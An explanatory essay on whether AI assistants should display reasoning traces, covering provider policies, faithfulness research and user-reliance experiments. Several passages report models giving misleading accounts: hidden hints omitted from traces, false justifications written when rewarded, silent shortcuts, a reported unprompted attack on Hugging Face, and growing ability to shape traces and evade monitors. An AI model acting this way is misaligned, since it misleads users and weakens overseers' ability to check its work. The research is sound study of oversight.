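# Should AI assistants show users their reasoning when their makers profit from engagement?

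## What an assistant shows while it reasons

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. Many of these models now write out intermediate working before they answer. In this working, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, they restate the problem, try an approach, check it and sometimes abandon it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. The *provider*, the company that runs the assistant, decides whether users see all of the trace, a shortened version or none of it. That decision is contentious because the trace may not match how the model arrived at its answer, and because the provider may gain when people use the assistant more.

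### From prompt to screen

Suppose a user is choosing between two phone plans. Plan A costs $25 a month with 10 GB of data, plus $5 for each extra gigabyte. Plan B costs $40 a month with unlimited data. The user needs about 12 GB a month and asks the assistant which plan to take.

The assistant's software joins this message to any standing instructions from whoever built the product and feeds the sequence to the model. The model converts the text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. This numerical processing is the *underlying computation*. It produces both the trace and the answer, and it contains no sentences for a user to read.

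The assistant writes its reasoning trace first. In this example, it might calculate that two extra gigabytes bring Plan A to $35, which is $5 less than Plan B, and that the plans cost the same at 13 GB, so Plan A would cost more in a 14 GB month. It then recommends Plan A unless the user's data use is growing.

Every token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the trace matters even when nobody reads it. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The episode is good evidence that later output depends on having the trace available, but much weaker evidence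 that any particular sentence in a trace is the reason for a particular answer.

*Displayed reasoning* is whatever the user is shown as the assistant's reasoning. In the phone plan example, it could be the entire trace or a single line about comparing monthly costs. A shortened or rewritten version of the trace is a *thinking summary*.

Now suppose the user then asks why the assistant chose Plan A. The reply (it saves you $5 a month) is an *after-the-fact explanation*, which the model writes once the answer is fixed. It can look just like displayed reasoning, but the model may no longer have the trace to consult. OpenAI describes a multi-step conversation in which the system keeps the questions and answers from each step but discards the reasoning tokens. The model then has to work out a justification from the question and its earlier answer, much as an outsider would.

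### How software splits the trace from the answer

OpenAI's gpt-oss models make the mechanism easy to inspect because the company has released their weights (the numbers that define a model) for anyone to run. The models write in three channels. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the reasoning trace goes in the `analysis` channel and the answer goes in the `final` channel. The third, `commentary`, can carry function calls, which are requests to outside software, such as one to look up a current tariff.

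The programmer Ronacher (2026) describes the steps in *What Is Reasoning*. The model writes a special token that opens a channel, then the channel's name, then ordinary text, then a token that closes the message. A parser, a small program that reads the output as it arrives, detects these markers and sends the text after the analysis marker into a separate stream. In the phone plan example, the arithmetic would go into one stream and the recommendation into another, and the app could print either or both.

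The text between the special markers is the same kind of text as the answer, and the model puts its reasoning in the analysis channel because it was trained to. Ronacher calls this a learned convention, and it can fail. A user can sometimes trick a model into writing its reasoning in the answer. Some older models, with their reasoning mode switched off, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool and discarded the output.

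Other models format their reasoning differently. DeepSeek's R1 places its trace between an opening and a closing tag, followed by the answer. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, a guide to software for running such models, warns that some variants leave out the opening tag, so a parser cannot rely on finding both. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, has to handle all these conventions. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, it looks for a dedicated field in the response, a pair of tags, or a provider's own interface for reasoning.

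Once the trace sits in its own stream, the provider can pass it on whole, summarise it or leave it out.

The provider usually has a second model summarise the reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that this is a different model from the one that answers, and that the answering model never receives the summary. Anthropic also says the summary preserves the key ideas of the original. OpenAI's summarising model is also meant to block harmful content. Although a second model writes it, the summary can read like a first-person report. In a sample from OpenAI, someone asks for the capital of France, and the six-word answer follows a summary of some seventy words. The summary, written as "I", covers how well known the fact is and whether to add "just a hint of that charm".

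A provider that leaves out the reasoning trace returns an empty field. The reasoning still exists and still costs money. One sample bill from OpenAI shows 1,186 tokens of output, of which 1,024 were reasoning and 162 were the answer. With Claude, the developer's computer receives the full trace in encrypted form, and the developer's software has to send it back with the next message so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Google uses a similar method for Gemini, and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describes one for Grok, the assistant from the company formerly known as xAI.

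When an app shows no reasoning, therefore, the provider may have withheld a long trace or the model may have produced none. Claude models that decide for themselves when to reason can skip it on simple requests, and UK AISI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens on easy prompts even at high effort settings. The developer's software can detect which case applies, but users can find out only if the app shows them.

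### From hidden to open and back

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024 and hid its raw reasoning trace from users. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which showed its chain of thought before each answer. The technology newsletter Platformer considered this visible reasoning a neglected part of R1's success, in addition to its low price and the general surprise that a Chinese company had built it. Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* compares the effect to having an assistant who, before starting a task, tells you what they think you want and how they plan to do it.

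Platformer also presents R1 as the first reasoning model to do this, which is a little too strong. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, as it stood on 29 January 2025, describes a model that could already return its thinking process to developers who turned the option on. Google advised them to consider how much of it to show their own users.

For a few months, more AI companies made their models' raw reasoning traces visible. Anthropic did so with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Grok 3 Mini followed in April, and the file-storage company Box lists the model's raw traces as accessible in a description for its customers, *xAI Grok 3 Mini Reasoning Beta*.

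Two of these companies then reversed course. When Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it began replacing long traces with summaries. Its developer guide from that year, *Extended thinking*, therefore distinguishes the behaviour of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from that of the Claude 4 models. The change looked small at the time because Anthropic said that about 5% of traces needed summarising and showed the rest in full. Around the same time, Google replaced the detailed thoughts in AI Studio, its workbench for developers, with summaries.

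Google's users objected at length in *Massive Regression*, a thread on the company's developer forum. One person said the trace used to reveal when the model had subtly misunderstood a request, or had failed to process a document that the final answer then treated as found. Another said it often showed them that they had forgotten to supply some context. Others had read it to learn how to approach a problem. People who post complaints on a developer forum are not a representative sample of users, and their reports include no measurements. But the reports do show that some people had a practical use for the trace, and that a summary like "I'm analysing the request" did not serve it.

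The next reduction came with Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the launch came amid weeks of complaints that the previous model had quietly got worse. The API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, no longer returned even a summary of the model's reasoning unless developers asked for one. Docker, which makes tools for programmers, documents the change and has its agent software request the summary so that the reasoning stays visible.

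Anthropic confirms the report about Opus 4.7, though a developer can restore the summary by changing one setting. That setting defaults to "summarized" on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. On Opus 4.7 and later models it defaults to "omitted", which returns an empty field. No setting returns the raw trace. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that the default also blanks the short notes this newer model writes between steps of a long task, so an app that relays these notes to its users stops showing them without any error message.

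### What five assistants show today

A provider's own app and its programming interface can show reasoning differently, most clearly with Claude. The interface omits the summary of Claude's reasoning by default. In the consumer app, a user with thinking switched on sees a timer and an expandable "Thinking" section with a summary, according to Anthropic's *更改模型、工作量和思考设置* (a help page on changing the model, effort and thinking settings). If Anthropic's safety systems flag part of the reasoning, the text stops and the user sees a message that the rest is unavailable.

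DeepSeek remains the exception among the five. In DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the chain of thought arrives in a separate field beside the answer. An earlier version of the company's documentation also told developers that they could "view, display, and distill" the chain of thought, which permitted them to train other models on it.

The table gives the date of the documentation behind each row.

| Product | Provider | What it shows or returns | Date checked |
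|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer apps** | | | |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | A summary, which a second model screens for harmful content | 3 June 2026 |
| Claude | Anthropic | A summary in an expandable section, when thinking is on | 1 September 2026 |
| **Programming interfaces** | | | |
| GPT models | OpenAI | No raw trace; a summary if the developer requests it | 4 June 2026 |
| Claude | Anthropic | No raw trace; from Opus 4.7 on, a summary only if the developer requests it | 25 November 2026 |
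| Gemini | Google | No raw trace; a summary if the developer requests it | 6 September 2026 |
| Grok | SpaceXSI | A summary for Grok 4.7; the trace itself only in encrypted form | 23 November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | The chain of thought, in a separate field | 25 August 2026 |

The rows for Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek cover only the programming interface. Google, SpaceXSI and DeepSeek can show more or less than this in their own apps, so the table supports no conclusion about those apps. Some rows also rely on guides older than the newest models. OpenAI's two guides predate GPT-6, and Google's predates Gemini 4. The UK AISI guide of 22 November 2026, which covers the GPT-6 models, still has an option for requesting summaries from OpenAI, a sign that OpenAI still offers them.

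### The question and its premises

The company that decides whether the person choosing between two phone plans sees the assistant's reasoning may profit from keeping them in the conversation. If they can follow how the assistant reached Plan A, they can catch an arithmetic error or notice that it assumed the wrong amount of data. This argument for showing the reasoning is intuitive, but it works only if three premises hold.

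*The text reflects what produced the answer.* Suppose the trace compares costs at 12 GB, but the model would have picked Plan A regardless, because Plan A came first in the message. The user would then be checking arithmetic that didn't affect the recommendation. *Faithfulness* is how well the stated reasons match what influenced the answer. A thinking summary can be unfaithful in two ways, since the trace may misrepresent the computation and the summary may misrepresent the trace.

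Users need *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the assistant's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Seeing the calculation might help them judge the answer, for example by letting them spot that the assistant forgot the $5 charge. It might also make a wrong recommendation look careful and so encourage *overreliance*, which means accepting an answer that is wrong or that they should reject based on what they know.

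The provider trains the model, chooses the summariser and sets the defaults, so it selects the text that users see. It may also have a reason to distort that text if it has an *engagement incentive*, a reward for more frequent, longer or better-liked use, whether or not the user benefits. Four of the five providers in the table withhold the readable trace from outside developers, who therefore can't check a summary against the original. What a summary omits could matter a good deal. If a phone retailer had instructed its assistant to favour Plan B, the raw trace might repeat that instruction, but OpenAI advises companies using gpt-oss to keep developers' instructions off the user's screen.

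## How the displayed text relates to what the model computed

A user who checks an answer by reading the trace assumes the text records how the model reached it. If the trace doesn't match the computation, or the displayed text doesn't match the trace, the user is checking reasons that didn't produce the answer.

### Faithful, complete, readable, convincing

People who call a trace "transparent" may mean that it is faithful, complete (it leaves out nothing that influenced the answer), readable (the user can follow it), or convincing (the user comes away believing the answer). A user can tell at once whether a trace is readable or convincing. Nobody can establish that it is faithful or complete just by reading it, because that depends on what happened inside the model.

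The phone plan example helps distinguish these properties. Suppose the model recommended Plan A both because it costs $5 less at 12 GB and because it came first in the user's message. The table shows some traces the model might have written. The row that ends in Plan B assumes instead that a mistake in comparing the two prices determined the answer.

| Trace | Faithful | Complete | Readable | Convincing |
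|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plan A is $5 cheaper at 12 GB." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Plan A came first, but I disregarded the order. It is $5 cheaper." | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Twenty thousand tokens of shorthand that record both influences | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "$35 is more than $40, so take Plan B." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Plan A has better coverage," when the model had no information about coverage | No | No | Yes | Yes |

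The trace with the slip about $35 and $40 would help the user most, because the slip produced the recommendation and a user who catches it has found the real fault. The invented remark about coverage would do the most harm, because it reads well but played no part in the choice.

Claude can produce something close to that last case. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a forum copy of Anthropic's post about its research on the model's internals, describes a maths problem in which Claude chooses the final answer first and then finds steps that lead to it. A user who checks those steps can learn whether they are consistent with each other, but not why the model chose that answer.

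### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's explanation of how it did one small sum with the computation it performed. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59.

To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. One is approximate and adds something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5. A schoolchild would instead add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5.

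The researchers also asked the model for the sum in one word. It answered 95, and they asked how it got there. It described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. They traced the computation behind the 95 in this longer exchange and found the same rough estimate and last-digit table.

One explanation for the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds is that it learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its internal numbers until its sums came out right, but it learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the one. So a model can be good at a task, and at describing how people usually do it, without being able to report its own method.

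The evidence for the hidden route is indirect. Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model, an approximate copy in which 30 million "features" replace much of the original machinery. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "ends in 9". They diagrammed which features fed which, then tested the diagram by interfering with the original model. The last-digit feature for 6 and 9 was active even where nobody had asked for a sum, such as in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and gets 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as one would expect if the feature supplies the last digit.

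The researchers estimate that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases are the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The example also has limited application to reasoning traces, because Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote nothing before it answered 95 and gave its story about carrying the 1 only afterward. The example shows that a model can produce a fluent explanation without inspecting its computation, but it doesn't measure how often traces go wrong.

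The same paper also reports more favorable cases. When the model completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin, features for Texas become active as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced them with California features, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the one through Texas. If the model had written that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, its explanation would have been faithful but incomplete, because it would have left out the direct path.

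In a medical example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain that word, but features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis, so its explanation had named a real cause of the original answer.

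For a third patient, a man with fatigue and breathlessness, the model suggested asking about chest pain and carefully explained how the answer would change the diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from their diagram whether the model had weighed the diagnoses that way.

These explanations all read equally well. Researchers needed access to the model's internals to tell the true one from the false one, and in the case of the man with fatigue, they could not tell even with that access.

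### People do this too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a paper on how badly people explain their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one at the right-hand end. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation often rely on shared ideas about what usually causes such a choice, so an onlooker would give much the same reasons.

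The model's account of its sum fits this description well. It gave the reason that anyone would give for getting 95.

The comparison is limited because the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, when those reasons could no longer affect the choice. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and feeds into it. The stockings study is therefore better evidence about the reply to "why did you choose Plan A?" than about the trace that came before the recommendation. A provider can also train the model that writes the trace and have a second model rewrite it, whereas a shopper's explanation reaches the listener unedited.

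Models are also easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can routinely repeat a test with the options in a new order and no memory of the first trial. A shopper sent back to the same table of stockings would remember the first visit.

### The hint experiment

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this in a 2025 experiment on reasoning traces rather than later explanations. They gave two models hints about how to answer test questions and checked whether a hint that changed the answer also appeared in the trace, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

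The experimenter asks each question twice, first alone and then with a hint. Suppose a multiple-choice question has options A to D, and the model picks C when it sees the question alone. The experimenter then adds a note that points to B. If the model switches to B, the experimenter counts the hint as used. If it stays with C, there is no influence for the displayed reasoning to mention, so the experimenter leaves the pair out of the count.

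The experimenter then reads the trace that led to B. The model has disclosed its use of the hint if the trace mentions the note, but not if the trace justifies B purely on the merits.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Someone reading the traces would therefore have missed what changed the answer in 75% of those cases for Claude and 61% for R1.

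In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of saying that they had followed the hints. This is worse than giving no reason, because users who would have noticed a missing reason may accept a plausible false one and stop looking.

An omission in a test like this does establish something. If the hint changed the answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace is incomplete, and it is incomplete about something that decided the outcome. (An answer can also switch by luck, since the software picks tokens by probability, so a test of this kind has to separate the effect of the hint from chance.)

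The displayed reasoning may still have helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava made this point at the ACL conference in July 2026, according to Exame. They found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. The note pointing to B might lead the model to try B first, find a decent argument for it and stop. That argument would then be part of how the model reached B, even though the trace never mentions the note. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

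An omission is also poor evidence of intent to deceive. The model that added 36 and 59 gave a false account of its method, but the researchers could explain this by how it had learned to add and to explain, without assuming a motive to mislead. The 25% figure covers only cases in which somebody planted a cue and the cue changed the answer, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of Claude's traces are faithful.

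Even on the most charitable reading, the result is still bad for the user choosing a phone plan. A sound argument for Plan B is less useful to someone who doesn't know that the retailer told the assistant to favour Plan B. That instruction is an outside cue, much like the hints in the experiment, and a customer would want to see it in the trace.

Both models in the experiment date from early 2025, and there is no reason to expect the rates to stay the same, because training can change them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run separate from any product. In that run, training on the reasoning itself raised the share of shortcuts that the model took silently from 11.2% to 36.4%.

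Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar et al., 2026) describes a stage of training that rewards a model for traces that are informative about its own output. The researchers tried it on three models whose traces had become less useful for spotting misbehaviour, in one case because earlier training had compressed them, and the traces improved in all three. In models without such damage, the traces also became more relevant to the final answer. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model and its training, and one measured on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence of how faithful its successors' traces are.

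### When the model has to write things down

Defenders of reasoning traces reasonably object that these examples are too easy. A model can add two small numbers or follow a hint without writing anything down, so nothing forces the trace to reflect what the model computed. But some problems are too long for the model to solve without writing down the steps, and for those it has to rely on the trace.

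In the standard design, a language model passes the numbers for each token through a fixed stack of layers once, which limits how much it can work out before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more computation, the model can write an intermediate result as text and read it back on the next pass.

Suppose the user pastes in two years of phone bills and asks which plan would have been cheaper overall. The model has to work out 24 monthly charges for Plan A and keep a running total. If it can't do all of that internally, it has to write the running total in the trace, which makes the trace part of the calculation, like the written steps of a long multiplication. An error in one month's charge would carry through to the final figure, and the user could find it in the trace.

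In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that a lot of a model's capability comes from reasoning that it puts into words. He argues that because OpenAI tries to reward the outcome and leave the reasoning unsupervised, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the trace.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour as potentially far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports the policy specialist Peter Wildeford's view that the chains of thought were one of the only ways for OpenAI and outside evaluators to piece together what had happened.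 The traces would have been little use to the investigators if they were unrelated to what the models had computed.

I find no conflict between this evidence and the hint experiment once the two are put in terms of the four properties.

The investigators needed traces that contained some true and useful statements, while the hint experiment tested whether traces left out something that mattered. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories recommend reading traces as a safety measure but accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

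The reply also applies to less than it seems to. On a hard problem, the model may need to write down intermediate steps, such as 24 monthly charges, but it doesn't need to write down why it assumed that the user's habits would stay the same, or that a retailer's instruction was the deciding factor. The original question about two phone plans at 12 GB is also much closer in difficulty to adding 36 and 59 than to calculating two years of bills, so the model may not need the trace at all for everyday requests like that one.

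### How much recent models write down

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examines how different stages of building a model affect what outsiders can learn from its trace. According to Inc. Russia, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and finds that the newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps in detail.

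The researchers measured how well a model reasons without writing a chain of thought, and its controllability, or how far it can shape what appears in its chain of thought. Reasoning without a chain of thought improves when the base model (the model before its later training) gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture. Training by reward can increase controllability, as can training on other models' text.

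OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for what it wants to know. A model that can total the phone bills without writing anything might still write out every month correctly, so its trace would be accurate even though the answer didn't depend on it. Controllability has a similar weakness. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the trials, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading a monitor. The researchers still conclude from the two measures together that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

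That conclusion weakens the argument that a model must be using the written steps in its trace because it can't reach the answer without them. As models get better at reasoning without writing, that argument applies to fewer problems. A researcher who can edit the trace could test a given case by changing the total for March and letting the model continue. If the final answer stays the same, the model wasn't relying on that figure.

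Pachocki had already reported in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading traces was "progressively diminishing". He cited the growth of unwritten reasoning, models' increasing skill at manipulating their own reasoning, and the way reasoning now mixes with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described some of the same trends in December. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his response to OpenAI, he acknowledged that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without it appearing in the trace, and added that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its trace on request. These admissions are more credible because both companies have commercial reasons to present their models as easy to oversee.

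A dispute about the design of GPT-6 Astra made the same worry more concrete. In early September, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of the model with "recurrent depth", also known as a looped Transformer. Kahn explains that a looped model runs a token's numbers through the same block of layers several times before it produces any text. Each pass can advance the reasoning, but the results between passes are numbers that only the model can use, which some researchers call "neuralese". The technique is attractive because, in some studies, looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

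An ordinary model added 36 and 59 on two tracks between one token and the next, and none of those steps appeared in its text. A looped model can do more of this unwritten computation between tokens. It can still write a reasoning trace, and Pachocki and his colleagues responded to the report by saying that OpenAI had limited the looping in Astra to keep its reasoning legible. Several of the critics Kahn interviewed accepted that Astra might be no harder to read, but they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

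Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied that Astra's thinking had moved into a hidden layer, but said that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was not intentional. It is hard to tell from what OpenAI has published how much of the change comes from looping. In September, Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The November study, which he co-wrote, lists some architectural changes among the causes of better unwritten reasoning. The two statements are compatible if the architectural effect is small, but to settle the question OpenAI would have to publish the size of that effect in Astra.

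### From the trace to the screen

Even a faithful trace can mislead once it is summarised. Suppose the phone retailer's assistant writes in its trace that Plan A is $5 cheaper, but that it will recommend Plan B because it was instructed to favour that plan. A summariser could shorten this to "Compared monthly costs and data needs before choosing a plan", which is true but omits the instruction that decided the answer. The user would then think that the assistant chose Plan B for its price.

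A summary can also misrepresent the uncertainty in the model's reasoning. If a trace contains three interpretations of an ambiguous request and little reason for choosing one over the others, the summary may include only the chosen one. The user then can't tell that there were two others, or that one more sentence of context would have resolved the ambiguity.

Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas, but that depends on a judgement about which ideas are key. In a trace of several thousand tokens, the mention of an instruction or a hint might take up half a sentence. A summariser that keeps the main line of argument could reasonably drop it, even if it would be the most useful part to a suspicious reader.

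The losses at the two gaps compound. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace in 25% of the cases in which it changed the answer. If a summariser kept four out of five of those mentions, the user would see the hint in 20% of the cases. A better summariser could raise that to 25%, but hardly further, because it works from the trace, which leaves out the hint in the other 75%.

Researchers could easily extend the hint experiment to summaries by taking the traces that mention the hint, running them through a summariser, and counting the summaries that still mention it. Anyone can do this with DeepSeek's models, whose traces are open, and a summariser of their choice. Testing the summaries shown in ChatGPT or Claude requires the raw traces, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to run the test themselves or give an outside auditor access.

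## Whether seeing the reasoning helps people judge the answer

Suppose the trace is faithful and the summariser drops nothing that matters. The user choosing a phone plan then has an accurate account of how the assistant chose Plan A, but must still decide whether to take its advice. People who favour showing the reasoning assume that it improves that decision. Several research teams have tested this by showing some people an answer with reasoning and others the answer alone. Their results depend a good deal on what they counted as an improvement.

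### What counts as helping

An experiment can measure trust, agreement, accuracy or appropriate reliance, and one can rise while another falls. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually ask people to rate on a scale. *Agreement* is the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the assistant's answer. *Accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct. *Appropriate reliance* is measured by both how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

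| | The assistant is right | The assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts the answer** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The user rejects the answer** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Agreement adds up the top row and ignores whether the assistant was right. Accuracy adds up the two cells marked "appropriate", at least when there are only two possible decisions. (With five options, someone can reject the assistant's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.)

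Imagine an assistant that recommends a phone plan to 100 customers and is right for 80 of them. The figures below are invented.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 60 | 10 | 70% | 70% |
| Recommendation with reasoning | 76 | 19 | 95% | 77% |

Customers who read the reasoning were seven points more accurate than those who saw only the recommendation, but they rejected only one in twenty wrong recommendations, while the other group rejected half. A provider could truthfully advertise the higher accuracy even though these customers caught far fewer errors. Someone who accepted every recommendation unread would be 80% accurate and beat both groups, so when an assistant is usually right, accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether people can spot its mistakes.

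### A hiring decision with information the AI lacked

People often know something relevant that the assistant doesn't. The phone customer may be about to start a long train commute and plan to stream films on it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, built an experiment around this situation. (This Chen is not the one who ran the hint experiment.)

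In one experiment, 752 people recruited online acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. In the second half of the task, participants also saw a rating for "personality fit", which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. A statistical formula determined which candidates were good hires, and it gave personality fit the largest weight. Participants had to infer the pattern from ten past decisions.

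For each candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision. They judged 20 candidates without the fit rating and 20 with it. The AI never had that rating, and the researchers told participants so before the second half.

One group saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. Another saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw a longer text with three lines of argument.

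| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the participant and the AI had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when the participant also knew the candidate's fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing the fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Agreement with the AI fell in every group once participants knew the candidate's fit, as it should have, because they now had better information than the AI. It fell by 11.5 points among people who saw no reasoning, but by only 8.7 points among those who saw the brief version and 9.0 among those who saw the extensive one. People who read the reasoning moved away from the AI's advice less, even though they knew what information it lacked. The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference to how often they agreed.

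The design rules out two simple explanations. Participants had committed to their own decision before they saw the AI's, so they weren't just adopting the first answer they saw. They also can't have assumed that the AI had considered personality fit.

The effects are small, however. A four-point rise in agreement is less than one extra decision in 20 candidates. The loss of accuracy is also smaller than it appears. The gain in the table is a group's accuracy in the second half of the task minus its accuracy in the first, so it shrinks if people do worse in the second half or better in the first. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI was more accurate than the participants and deferring to it helped. The harm in the second half must therefore be less than the 3.2-point difference in gain between the first and last groups.

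They also measure trust by agreement, and they don't separate extra agreement with right recommendations from extra agreement with wrong ones. Some of the extra agreement may have been sensible, but the smaller gain in accuracy suggests that some of it was not.

A more serious limitation is that participants read a one-sided argument written to sound like live thought, not the model's original reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced reasoning that was far too long for the task, so the researchers had it rewritten. They asked for three reasons that supported the final decision, in the first person, "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". For the brief version, they asked for a clear decision with no suggestion that the case was difficult.

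The researchers expected a raw trace to help people partly by showing doubts and contradictions, many of which the rewriting in the hiring experiment would have removed. A 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues gives some support to that expectation. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but inconsistencies in the explanations made them rely less on the wrong ones.

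The hiring experiment is therefore weak evidence about raw traces and better evidence about tidy summaries. It is still useful, because most providers that show any reasoning show summaries.

### Ten problems from a law school test

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested a summary that the model's provider produced. They gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In one, participants had to choose which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. They had to consult an AI chatbot at least once for each problem and could then question it as much as they liked.

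One group saw only the chatbot's answer, a second saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace. The researchers chose the ten problems so that the AI models would get five wrong, which gave participants errors to catch.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
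| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal, from −3 to +3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The first two columns give the cleanest comparison because both groups used the same model. People who saw summaries trusted the AI more and found it more interesting and exciting to use (the appeal score), but they solved no more problems than the other group. Given the spread of scores, a true benefit larger than about a quarter of a problem in ten is unlikely. The result is therefore reasonably good evidence that the summaries didn't help much, not just a failure to find an effect.

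People who saw the reasoning spent an average of 59 minutes on the study, compared with 43 minutes for people who saw only answers, although some of their time went on extra questions about the reasoning. A provider that judged the feature by satisfaction and time spent would consider it a success.

The full-trace group did worse than both of the others, but the trace may not be the cause, or the only one, because this group also used a different model and saw the answer in a different way. GPT-5 doesn't expose its raw trace, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model that does. The two models had the same score on the ten problems, but they may have differed in style and in how plausible their mistakes were. The researchers also hid the final answer behind a button in this group to encourage people to read the trace first.

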